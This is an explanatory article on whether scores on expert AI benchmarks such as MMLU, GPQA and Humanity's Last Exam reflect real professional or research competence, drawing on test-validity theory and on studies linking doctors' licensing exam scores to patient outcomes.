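# Whether expert-level question answering measures professional or research competence

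## Expert question sets and the competence inferred from them

An expert question set is a collection of questions, meant to require graduate-level or specialist knowledge, that researchers use to measure what AI systems can do. Two of the best known are GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that its makers called "Google-proof", and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects. Most of the systems tested are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and people commonly take a high score to mean that the model is an expert, able to do the work of a physician, an engineer or a research chemist. The strength of that inference depends on how answering such questions relates to doing such work.

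The questions are closed, meaning that each has one answer fixed in advance, which the test-taker either picks from a list or gives as a short reply. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that 24% of the questions in HLE are multiple-choice and the rest require an exact short answer. HLE excludes open-ended questions and matters of interpretation, and a second model compares each reply with the answer key. Marking therefore takes little work, and two laboratories that test the same model in the same way should get nearly the same score.

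In testing, validity is how well evidence and argument support an inference from a score. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes the definition in the joint *Standards* of three American bodies for educational research, psychology and measurement, which ties validity to an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. By this definition, no test is valid or invalid in itself. A high HLE score may be good evidence that a model knows a lot of organic chemistry but poor evidence that a laboratory could leave it in charge of a synthesis. Checking the second inference requires a criterion, the outcome that a score is supposed to predict, such as patients' survival or a supervisor's rating.

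### The four steps from answers to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that validation should work like the examination of an argument. Whoever relies on a score first sets out the steps that lead from the answers to the conclusion, then looks for the evidence behind each step. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, apply this account to the examinations that admit people to professions. For an AI system and an expert question set, the steps are:

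1. Scoring: from the system's answers to a score.
2. Generalisation: from the score to ability on questions of this kind, including those that nobody asked.
3. Extrapolation: from that ability to competence at work.
4. Use: from competence to a decision, such as letting the system advise patients or restricting its release.

Each step can fail while the other three hold. Scoring fails if the key is wrong, if the marking program misreads a reply, or if the test-taker has already seen the questions. Margolis and colleagues describe a score as reflecting performance under standard conditions by people with no prior knowledge of the test's specific content. This cannot be assumed for AI systems. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues list models released after HLE's publication separately because their builders had access to the questions.

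How well a score generalises depends partly on how the questions were sampled. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, scored 25.3% on HLE in the same paper, with a margin of 1.7 points either way. This matches the usual formula for a 95% interval: 1.96 × √(0.253 × 0.747 / 2,500) ≈ 0.017. The margin covers only chance in which questions were drawn. It would be just as wide if one answer in ten in the key were wrong, and it doesn't account for mathematics making up 41% of the set. Margolis and colleagues warn that systematic errors can be hard to identify and can damage the conclusions people draw from a score.

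Calling a model an expert depends on extrapolation, which is much harder to support than the first two steps. Testing organisations have well-understood methods for writing, marking and balancing an examination, but what happens at work depends on much besides the candidate's knowledge. Margolis and colleagues point out that in medicine it depends on whether patients follow advice and how well a team works together, and that a physician who picks the right action in a multiple-choice test may still not take it on the ward. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's account to machine learning, names two ways a test can fail to measure the intended ability. The test may leave out part of the ability ("construct underrepresentation"), or the scores may depend on something other than the ability ("construct irrelevance"). Skill at eliminating implausible options would be an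 example of the second.

Whether to use a system depends on more than its competence. A clinic that finds a system's diagnoses as good as its average physician's still has to ask who is responsible for the errors and whether staff would catch them in time. Similarly, licensing boards typically require a course of education and a period of supervised work in addition to an examination.

A claim is justified only if every step it relies on holds, so bolder claims need more evidence. The claim "This model is good at HLE-style questions" relies only on scoring and generalisation. "This model could do a junior researcher's job" also relies on extrapolation, and more questions of the same kind will not provide evidence for that step.

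### What professional and research work includes

Competence is the ability to do the actual work of a profession or science to an accepted standard. Medicine has the most developed literature on it. Epstein and Hundert (2002), in *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence*, define a physician's competence as the habit of using knowledge, technical skill, reasoning, communication, emotions and values with good judgement in daily practice. Core knowledge is one of some thirty dimensions they list. They give the example of a student who can suture well, knows the anatomy of the bile ducts and can draw the chemical pathway that produces bilirubin, but may still fail to diagnose and manage a patient with gallstones. They also cite Donald Schön, a theorist of professional education, who saw competence as the ability to handle ambiguous problems and make decisions with limited information,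 not just to know facts and solve clear-cut problems.

Outside medicine too, professional work usually begins before there is a question to answer. Someone has to choose the problem. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk with a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. The professional then obtains missing information, by ordering a scan or calling a supplier, and weighs conflicting evidence. Many occupations require physical skill, and many tasks last days or weeks and require people to catch their own mistakes. A competent professional also knows when not to answer, because the data are inconclusive or because someone else should take the case.

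A closed question leaves out most of what professional work demands, because its author has already chosen the problem, supplied the information and made sure that experts agree on the answer. Declining to answer counts as a failure. Humanity's Last Exam does ask models to state their confidence in each answer, which partly measures whether they know their limits, but the accuracy figure that people usually quote doesn't include this. Much professional work now takes place entirely on a computer, but some still requires physical skill, so a claim that a model can do "engineering" has to specify how much of the occupation it covers.

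Competence also varies with circumstances. Epstein and Hundert compare two 52-year-old women with similar symptoms. One is a well-insured business executive who arrives in an emergency department with new chest pain, and the other is homeless and uninsured and gets occasional care at an inner-city clinic. Looking after them takes different skills, even though a question about chest pain could have the same correct answer for both.

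Research competence consists of much the same abilities in different proportions. A researcher has to find an unanswered question worth the time, devise a way to answer it, notice when a striking result is an artefact, and persuade other specialists that the finding holds. There is no answer key, because the answer does not exist until the work is done. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, presents a test built from the tasks of practising professionals and academics. It describes expert problem-solving in general as ill-structured, with ambiguity, conflicting constraints, and a large specialist literature to bring together.

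### Miller's ladder

In *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990), the medical educator George Miller argued that no single method of assessment could cover the complexities of medical practice, as *Amending Miller's Pyramid to Include Professional Identity Formation* (2016) recounts. He proposed four levels, each with its own methods, which medical schools usually draw as a pyramid.

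At the bottom level, the trainee *knows*, and can recall facts, principles and theories. A trainee who *knows how* can solve problems and describe procedures. One who *shows how* demonstrates this in a controlled setting, often with an actor playing the patient. *Does* refers to real practice. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, stresses that this top level concerns what doctors do in their normal work, while the lower three concern what they do in an artificial test. The difference matters because, as Epstein and Hundert report, clinicians may behave differently when they are being examined.

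Closed questions belong to the lower two levels. Memorial University's *Summative Assessment Procedure for Phase 4 Courses*, a medical school policy, puts multiple-choice questions under "knows" and the more demanding ones under "knows how". HLE has both kinds. Its guidelines allow questions about precise historical details and local customs, which test recall, and it also has mathematical problems that require reasoning.

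Making a question harder does not move it up the ladder. A question about a fact that only a dozen people know is very difficult, but it is still on the bottom rung. *Xpertbench* makes the related criticism that the makers of recent question sets keep raising the difficulty, yet each item is still an isolated question with a single answer. To reach "shows how", a tester has to give the system a piece of work to produce, and to reach "does", the tester has to observe the system in use.

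### A hummingbird's tail and a test bench

One sample question in the HLE paper concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail and their nearest relatives lack. The bone is a sesamoid, which means it is embedded in a tendon, in this case the broad, flat tendon of the depressor caudae muscle. The test-taker must give the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

To answer, a person has to understand the anatomical terms and then remember the number of tendons, find it in a specialist description, or work it out from a thorough knowledge of how birds' tails are built. Very few people could do this unaided. But someone else has already noticed the bone, dissected the tail, decided that the tendons were worth counting and counted them. The question also gives every fact the answerer needs and no misleading ones. Because the answer is a small whole number, a person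 could guess it and get the same mark as an ornithologist who knew it.

GDPval, by contrast, is OpenAI's collection of tasks based on real work products. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for equipment that winds cable and delivers a 3D model of the bench with PowerPoint slides. No answer key could list the right answers, because many different benches would work. The engineer must work out what the bench has to measure and what loads it has to bear, choose parts that fit together, and trade stiffness against weight or precision against cost. Whoever builds the bench must be able to use the model, and people who did not design it must be able to understand the slides. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that the tasks take an experienced professional about seven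 hours on average. Other professionals judge the results by comparing them with a human's work.

Even this task is more clearly defined than a real job, because someone had already decided that a test bench was needed and written down what it was for. Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that help by cutting the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the context. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge.

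### Whether the scores track a general ability

Some argue that scores on such questions matter because they track a general ability that carries over to work. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues emphasise mathematics in HLE to test deep reasoning that applies across many academic fields. On this view, a system that answers hard questions in a hundred unrelated subjects must have a great deal of knowledge and some skill in using it, both of which are useful almost anywhere. Human examinations lend some support. Margolis and colleagues cite many studies in which physicians with better examination results also gave better care, even though the examinations tested little besides knowledge and judgement.

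*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis, extracts a set of underlying capabilities from a large sample of results on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of model scores. These capability estimates predicted results on unfamiliar kinds of test more accurately than estimates from scaling laws, which start from a model's size. The scores therefore reflect something wider than the particular test. Because the predicted results were also test scores, this is good evidence for generalisation to other tests but not for extrapolation to professional or research work.

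The opposing view is that the scores measure something narrower. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that a language model that does well in the bar exam has shown only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not that it can counsel a nervous client or exercise judgement in an ambiguous case. They accept that a student with the same result will probably make a competent lawyer. Research on people also gives this view some support. *Assessment of professional competence*, a review of work on medical assessment, lists among the best-documented findings that competence is specific, not generic. There are hints of the same in AI systems. Different models led in different fields on *Xpertbench*'s professional tasks, which a single general ability would not produce. GPT-5.4 was far ahead in finance but weak in science and engineering,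 while Claude Opus 4.6 excelled in law and the humanities.

Riemer and Peter go too far when they conclude that for AI a test measures only performance on the test itself. If that were so, scores would bear no relation to anything a model does elsewhere, and the thesis on the OpenLLM Leaderboard already counts against that. Their comparison with the law student is stronger. A bar exam can test so little because most candidates already have the abilities it leaves out. They have usually been through law school, and they have all spent their lives dealing with other people, asking when they do not understand and finishing what they start. A language model acquires its knowledge differently, so a model with the tested abilities may lack the untested ones, and each system has to be checked for them.

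Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) states that high accuracy on the exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed, verifiable questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". A question set might rank models correctly, so that the higher scorer is nearly always more useful at work, and still not show whether the best of them can work unsupervised. Checking the ranking requires many models with both a test score and a result on some separate measure of useful work. To judge whether any of them is competent, we have to compare it with people who do the job, on the tasks that make up the job.

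## How question sets grew harder, from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

Between 2020 and 2025, AI researchers published a series of expert question sets, most because models had come close to the maximum score on an earlier one. The sets differ in who wrote the questions and whose scores models are measured against. Both differences affect how closely a high score reflects what professionals do.

### MMLU and the licensing examinations

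Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU, the first test in the series, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). They had seen models reach human-level scores on two collections of language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, about a year after each came out, and they wanted to test subjects that people have to study. Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions from free online sources, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Some came from practice material for professional licensing exams, such as the US Medical Licensing Examination. One of these describes a man who bleeds during the removal of his thyroid gland and afterwards has low blood calcium. The test-taker has to pick, from four blood vessels, the one whose damage explains this.

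Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the format because a program can grade a multiple-choice answer, and nobody had a good standard way to grade free text.

The MMLU paper gives two human scores. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, got 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, since no group of experts sat the test. Where an examination's results were available, the paper used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the medical licensing questions. Elsewhere it used what it calls an educated guess. "Expert level" on MMLU therefore means a very good examination candidate, a different one in each subject, rather than a practising doctor or lawyer. It is hard to imagine one person reaching 89.8% across all 57 subjects.

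Early models scored far below this. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model that its builders had trained further on other question sets, did best with 48.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, barely above chance. GPT-3 could complete the mnemonic for the order of operations, which is the *knows* level of Miller's ladder, but it fell short of *knows how* when it gave 3 as the value of (1 + 1) × 2.

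GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023. More than a year later, the other leading models still scored between 86% and 87%. They have since passed 90%, which is above the estimated expert score.

### More options and longer reasoning

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suspected that the scores had bunched because of flaws in the test. With only three wrong options, a model could often find the right one by a shortcut. Most questions tested recall, and some had faulty answers that no model could match. Their revised set, MMLU-Pro, has 12,032 questions in 14 fields. They ran eight small models on the old questions and discarded 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They then added problems from a website of science and engineering exercises and from two existing collections, one about applying theorems and one from college exams. GPT-4-Turbo wrote more wrong options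 so that most questions had ten options in total, and experts checked them. Random guessing on the new set scores about 11%.

GPT-4o had the best score on MMLU-Pro at launch, 72.6%, and GPT-4-Turbo got 63.7%. The two models had been one point apart on MMLU. Wang and colleagues also compared the answers a model gave immediately with those it gave after writing out its reasoning. Writing out the reasoning didn't improve most models' scores on MMLU, but it raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points, so the new questions did need several steps of work. Of the 120 GPT-4o mistakes they examined, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

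MMLU-Pro is harder because its questions take more steps of reasoning and offer ten answer options. Only the added reasoning has to do with competence, since engineers have to carry derivations through several steps but don't pick answers from a list at work. The extra options make the score more exact without making the test more like engineering.

The revision lasted about as long as its predecessor. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max led in November 2026 with 89.6%, a tenth of a point ahead of a Claude model.

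### GPQA and its two groups of people

GPQA dates from 2023, before MMLU-Pro. Its makers had specialists write new questions instead of collecting them from the internet. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes it as 448 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts had PhDs or were working towards them.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, prints some sample questions in *GPQA Diamond*. In one of them, two chemists are leaving a laboratory, and one complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". The test-taker has to say what this probably means. The answer is that the compounds have similar polarities. Chemists often separate substances by letting a solvent carry them up a coated plate, and two substances of similar polarity travel about the same distance and end up in the same spot. Somebody who has done this will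 see the point at once. A physicist who hasn't may well choose the option about molecules binding to each other. (The chemist still has to get the compounds apart, which the question does not ask about.)

The human scores usually quoted for GPQA are 65% for experts in the question's field and 34% for non-experts. The non-experts were highly skilled, motivated and well resourced, yet they scored about the same as Mechanical Turk workers did on MMLU. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The 31-point gap is good evidence that the questions require training in the field, and that general cleverness and effort do not make up for a lack of it. This is stronger evidence than MMLU's estimate could provide. But the gap only compares chemists with non-chemists, so it does not show whether good chemists outscore poor ones, which is what an employer would want to know.

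It also matters which questions the experts answered. Nearly everyone now uses a 198-question subset called Diamond. According to Vals AI, it contains the questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one in three non-experts did. Voss and many others give 65% as the experts' average on Diamond, but the original checkers must have scored far higher, because the subset was made of questions they got right. The figure makes more sense for the wider collection, which also contained questions of doubtful quality. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* estimates, from experts' assessments, that 74% were objective. A new group of specialists might do worse on Diamond than the first group, because the selection also kept questions that the first group guessed correctly. Still, the claim that a model with 70% on Diamond has "beaten PhDs" compares the model's score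 on the filtered questions with the experts' score on the wider collection.

Models have passed every version of the human figure. In Vals AI's runs on Diamond, GPT-3.5 scored 30.6% and the two versions of GPT-4o scored between 50% and 54%. o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 73.2%. When Vals AI archived the test in September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score, 95.45%.

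### SuperGPQA and the neglected fields

GPQA covers three sciences. *SuperGPQA* (2025), from the research group M-A-P with ByteDance Seed and 2077.AI, covers 285 graduate-level fields with 26,529 questions and an average of 9.67 options each. It was a response to earlier sets, which left out most of light industry, agriculture and the service trades and so offered little evidence about many professions.

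Experts picked the source material, preferably worked examples from textbooks, and students at leading Chinese universities turned it into multiple-choice questions in English. Several models then answered the questions, and experts spent over half an hour on each one that looked suspicious. At first the students had chosen the sources, but the experts judged most of what they found too easy or unreliable. Exercise websites caused more trouble, since many of their published solutions were wrong. Leading models often gave the same wrong answers with the same wrong working, which suggests that they had learned them from those sites.

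DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had the highest score when the set launched, 61.8%. It correctly answered 63.6% of the questions labeled easy, 63.6% of those labeled medium and 56.9% of those labeled hard. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, dropped from 44.8% on easy questions to 20.0% on hard ones. The features that make a question hard for one model may therefore have little effect on another model's accuracy.

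SuperGPQA covers many fields but few kinds of work. Science, engineering and medicine make up 77% of the questions, and agriculture has 485, less than 2%. The agricultural questions average 27 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few to include a farm's soil records, debts or last year's weather, so a high score would not show that a model can advise a farmer.

### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* described good results on MMLU and GPQA as no longer strong signals of progress. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, made the exam with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper accompanying the first release in January 2025, presented 3,000 questions as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". After public review, the makers settled on 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether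 a model had merely learned the published ones.

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could be a co-author of the paper. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the version in *Nature*, reports more than 70,000 attempted submissions. Human reviewers saw a question only if the leading models of the day had failed it. About 13,000 questions met that condition, and reviewers narrowed them to 6,000 candidates.

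Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, by far the largest share. Biology and medicine together account for 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4% and other subjects 9%. About one question in seven includes an image that the model must interpret. Some questions require long reasoning about abstract structures, while others depend on knowledge that few people have. For example, one asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Another gives a psalm verse in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to the latest research on a medieval pronunciation tradition.

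Because the multiple-choice questions are a minority and have at least five options each, blind guessing would score less than 5%. At the exam's launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. "Humanity's Last Exam" selected its questions partly because models of this generation failed them, and it warns against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

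### The missing score for human experts

Articles about HLE often add that human experts score about 90%. Voss gives this figure without a source and calls the gap of more than 40 points between experts and the best model without tools the most direct measure of where AI reasoning stands. The HLE paper has no such figure. For the paper, students from leading US universities solved samples of 200 questions to find mistakes, and they disagreed with the answer key at a rate of 15.4% for the public set. If that rate is right, a panel that always agreed with these students would score about 85%.

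The 90% figure may come from MMLU, which gave a similar estimate of 89.8% and also involved Dan Hendrycks, but this is a guess. Measuring "the human expert score" on HLE requires first deciding what it means. Any individual would score very low on the whole exam, probably below current models, because a topologist, for example, would fail the Hebrew question. If each question went to a specialist in its exact topic, the score would almost certainly be high, since such specialists wrote the questions. A middle option is to test, say, chemists on all the chemistry questions. The result would be comparable to GPQA's 65% and would help show how a model's breadth of knowledge compares with a working chemist's. Until someone runs such a test, there is no measured expert score to support claims that a model is above or below expert level on HLE.

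### Scores in 2026

Scores on HLE have still risen quickly. GPT-5's 25.3% from 2025 was soon surpassed. Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46.4%, GPT-5.4 Pro 44.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2%. Voss reports 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 without tools in April, almost 11 points above Scale AI's figure, and 57.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro with tools. Differences in how long a model may reason, or in the version of the questions, could account for the discrepancy, but it is slightly larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in Scale AI's list. On HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions that the makers released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has reached 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones because the selection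 of questions is different.

GPQA Diamond is an example of a saturated test. A score of 95.45% on its 198 questions means about nine wrong answers, with each question worth about half a point. The formula used for HLE's margin, 1.96 × √(0.9545 × 0.0455 / 198), gives about 2.9 points for GPQA Diamond. Fifteen models from seven companies are within that distance of the top of Vals AI's list. A different draw of questions could easily change their order, and some of the nine missed questions may have wrong answer keys. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5 was 94% and that the company considers the test saturated.

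A high score on a saturated test is still evidence of knowledge. A model that scores 95% on Diamond can very probably answer graduate-level science questions of this kind, which no model could do in 2022. But a customer can no longer use the test to rank fifteen models by their knowledge of chemistry.

### What the harder sets kept

| Set | Questions | Where they came from | Format | Blind guessing |
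|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (2020) | 15,908 | Free online sources, gathered by students | Four options | 25% |
| GPQA (2023) | 448 | Specialists in three sciences | Four options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | 12,032 | MMLU, an exercise website and two problem collections | Mostly ten options | About 11% |
| SuperGPQA (2025) | 26,529 | Textbooks and websites that experts chose | Nearly ten options on average | About 10% |
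| HLE (2025) | 2,500 | Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics | Mostly short answers | Under 5% |

Over five years the questions became more obscure, took longer to reason through and were harder to guess correctly. MMLU questions required only a single-letter answer. On HLE, reasoning models became more accurate as their reasoning grew longer, up to about 16,000 tokens; beyond that, accuracy fell.

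Every question set from MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has answers known in advance and is marked by machine. For MMLU, the testers took the letter to which the model gave the highest probability. For MMLU-Pro, a program searches the reply for "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second search if that fails, and picks an option at random if both fail. The model that marks HLE, o3-mini, is instructed not to solve the problem itself. None of these methods gives marks for reasoning, so a chemist who makes one slip at the end of a long derivation gets nothing, while a lucky guess gets full marks. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, Humanity's Last Exam encouraged contributors to alter the question, for instance by adding options, which makes lucky answers rarer.

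The harder sets also moved away from the professions. MMLU took questions from material that future doctors and psychologists use to prepare for their licences, so a good score had at least a loose connection with what those professions require of entrants. GPQA has no medicine, law or engineering. HLE has about 100 engineering questions, and its contributors wrote about whatever they knew that models did not, which for a scholar is often a narrow research speciality. SuperGPQA's subjects moved back towards the professions, but it kept the same kind of question. A rise from 45% on MMLU to 45% on HLE is therefore enormous progress in answering academic questions, but it does not show the same amount of progress towards doing a physician's job. HLE's makers hoped that pushing closed questions to their limit would hasten the move to tests of more open-ended abilities.

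### The Artificial Analysis index

That move is visible in how testers now rank models. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many tests on each new model, combines the results in an Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the full HLE, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations, outside version 5.0 of the index. Nine tests remain:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
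|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for 91 office tasks | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 workflows in business software | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Write answers based on long PDF documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source programs | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Do the same for 70 scientific tasks | 15% |
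| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 problems with a formula, number or short program | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 questions | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions without tools | 10% |

The first six add up to 65%. Closed questions, including HLE in its reduced form, account for the other 35%, so Artificial Analysis evidently still thinks they measure something worth knowing. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight depends on how rarely the model makes up an answer, which plain accuracy on MMLU or GPQA does not measure.

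Some of the tasks' scoring rules are closer to the standards of a workplace, where a serious breach would probably outweigh the work completed. In AutomationBench-AA, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a safety rule, however much of the task it finishes. In FrontierCode 2.0, a single serious fault gives a code change a score of zero. However, machines still do most of the marking, using automatic tests or a model that applies a rubric (a list of criteria for judging open-ended work).

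Artificial Analysis chose the weights in its index itself, giving a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. No survey of what professionals do would produce this equal split, and the company warns that the index may not apply to every use. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the company's page on that model, ranks the model first of 74, with 65 points against a median of 40 for comparable models. The score averages results on quite different scales, so it cannot mean that the model can do 65% of anyone's job.

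## How well written exams predict the job performance of people

Researchers have followed people who sat written exams through ten years of professional practice, which nobody has done with a language model. In most of the occupations they have studied, people with higher scores do somewhat better work. The size of that advantage and the reasons for it affect how much an employer can learn from an AI system's score.

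### Exam scores and patients' deaths

Medicine has the best evidence, because hospitals record deaths and licensing bodies keep scores. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini et al., 2014) studied doctors who had trained abroad and moved to the United States. These doctors must pass Step 2 Clinical Knowledge, a written part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The study found that each extra point on this exam was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death in hospital, after adjusting for how ill the patients were and for differences between doctors and between hospitals. A difference of one standard deviation, about 20 points, was associated with a 4% difference in risk.

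*Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* linked poor results in two postgraduate exams to later sanctions against British doctors. It also reports that about a decade separated the exam from the deaths in the other study, so the score must reflect something lasting. Neither study can show that knowledge caused the better outcomes, because nobody can assign exam scores to doctors at random.

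*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compares doctors' exam scores with ratings from people who had watched them work. The study covered 6,898 newly trained hospitalists (doctors who specialise in looking after hospital patients) and 455,120 of their patients' hospital stays. Each doctor had a score on the American Board of Internal Medicine certification exam and a set of "milestone ratings", which the training programme gives at the end of residency. The analysis adjusted for differences between hospitals.

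Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, and 9.3% less likely to return to hospital in that time. The milestone ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% more patient deaths than those with low ratings, but the margin of error included no difference.

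The 8% is a relative reduction. About 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, so it amounts to roughly one fewer death per 360 hospital stays. This result agrees fairly well with the older study. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of the top and bottom quarters are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, and the older study's 4% per standard deviation would give a 10% reduction. For deaths within 30 days, the relative reduction shrank to 3.5%, and the high scorers' patients did not go home any sooner.

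It is surprising that a written exam predicted deaths when ratings of observed work did not, because those ratings are much nearer the top of Miller's ladder. This may be because supervisors in different hospitals apply different standards, while every doctor sits the same exam. The ratings do predict other things. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that doctors whom supervisors had rated highly for professionalism and communication got better reviews from patients in their first year of independent work.

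No exam for doctors could predict much of the variation in which patients die. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* attributes 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death to the doctor and 12% to the hospital. Studies of exam scores should therefore adjust for the hospital, since otherwise a high scorer who gets a job in a better hospital would get credit for its nurses and equipment.

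Organisations with an interest in the exams produced some of this research. USMLE's *New Study* (2023) presents an analysis of nearly 200,000 hospital stays in Pennsylvania as further support for the licensing exam. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a critical commentary, points out that the analysis was written by people from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. The Pennsylvania analysis also linked high scores to shorter stays, which Gray and colleagues did not find. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) reports another 8% difference in seven-day deaths between the top and bottom quarters of scorers, among more than 4,000 practising hospitalists who took its newer knowledge test. The patients had been in hospital during the two years before the doctors began the test, so studying for it cannot explain the result.

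### Which questions predicted complaints

Some parts of an exam also predict job performance better than others. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed 3,424 doctors who took the Canadian clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints from patients, and 17% of the doctors had at least one upheld complaint.

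The doctors had taken a written exam and a clinical skills exam. The written exam had about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 "key feature" problems, which tested decisions in cases where a mistake could harm the patient. In the clinical skills exam, the doctors saw actors playing patients while examiners watched. The table shows how much higher the rate of upheld complaints was for doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on each part.

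| Part of the exams | Increase in upheld complaints |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 25% |
| Key feature problems | 51% |
| Communication with the actors | 38% |
| Taking a history and examining the actors | None |
| Written problem-solving after seeing the actors | 2% (could be chance) |

The key feature problems predicted complaints best, although they were a written test. For complaints about the quality of care, the increase was 77%, compared with an uncertain 29% for multiple-choice questions. The margins of error overlap, so the difference between the two formats may be smaller than it looks. But the key feature problems predicted complaints better even though they were much less reliable, meaning that a second set would have ranked the same doctors rather differently. Their advantage probably comes from the examiners looking for points at which doctors make harmful mistakes,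 whereas the makers of HLE looked for questions that AI models got wrong.

Doctors' communication scores were almost unrelated to their knowledge, with a correlation of 0.10 with the multiple-choice score (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for the top quarter, and most of this difference remained after Tamblyn and colleagues accounted for the key feature scores.

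Complaints became rarer as key feature scores rose from 450 to 600 (the average for first-time candidates is 500), but there was no consistent change above 600. If the same is true of other exams, doctors with superb scores may not do much better work than doctors with good ones.

Complaints are an imperfect measure of job performance, because a busy surgeon has more chances to receive them than a doctor with few patients, and the researchers did not know how many patients each doctor saw. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs both exams, partly funded the study and employed three of its co-authors.

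### Law and research

Many studies of exams test how well they predict scores on other exams. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a systematic review, found that people who did well in medical school exams usually did well in later national ones. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* reviews many similar studies, though in one of them licensing scores also predicted how teachers rated trainee neuroradiologists. Correlations between exams show that scores generalise to other exams, which is a weaker finding than a link with patients' survival.

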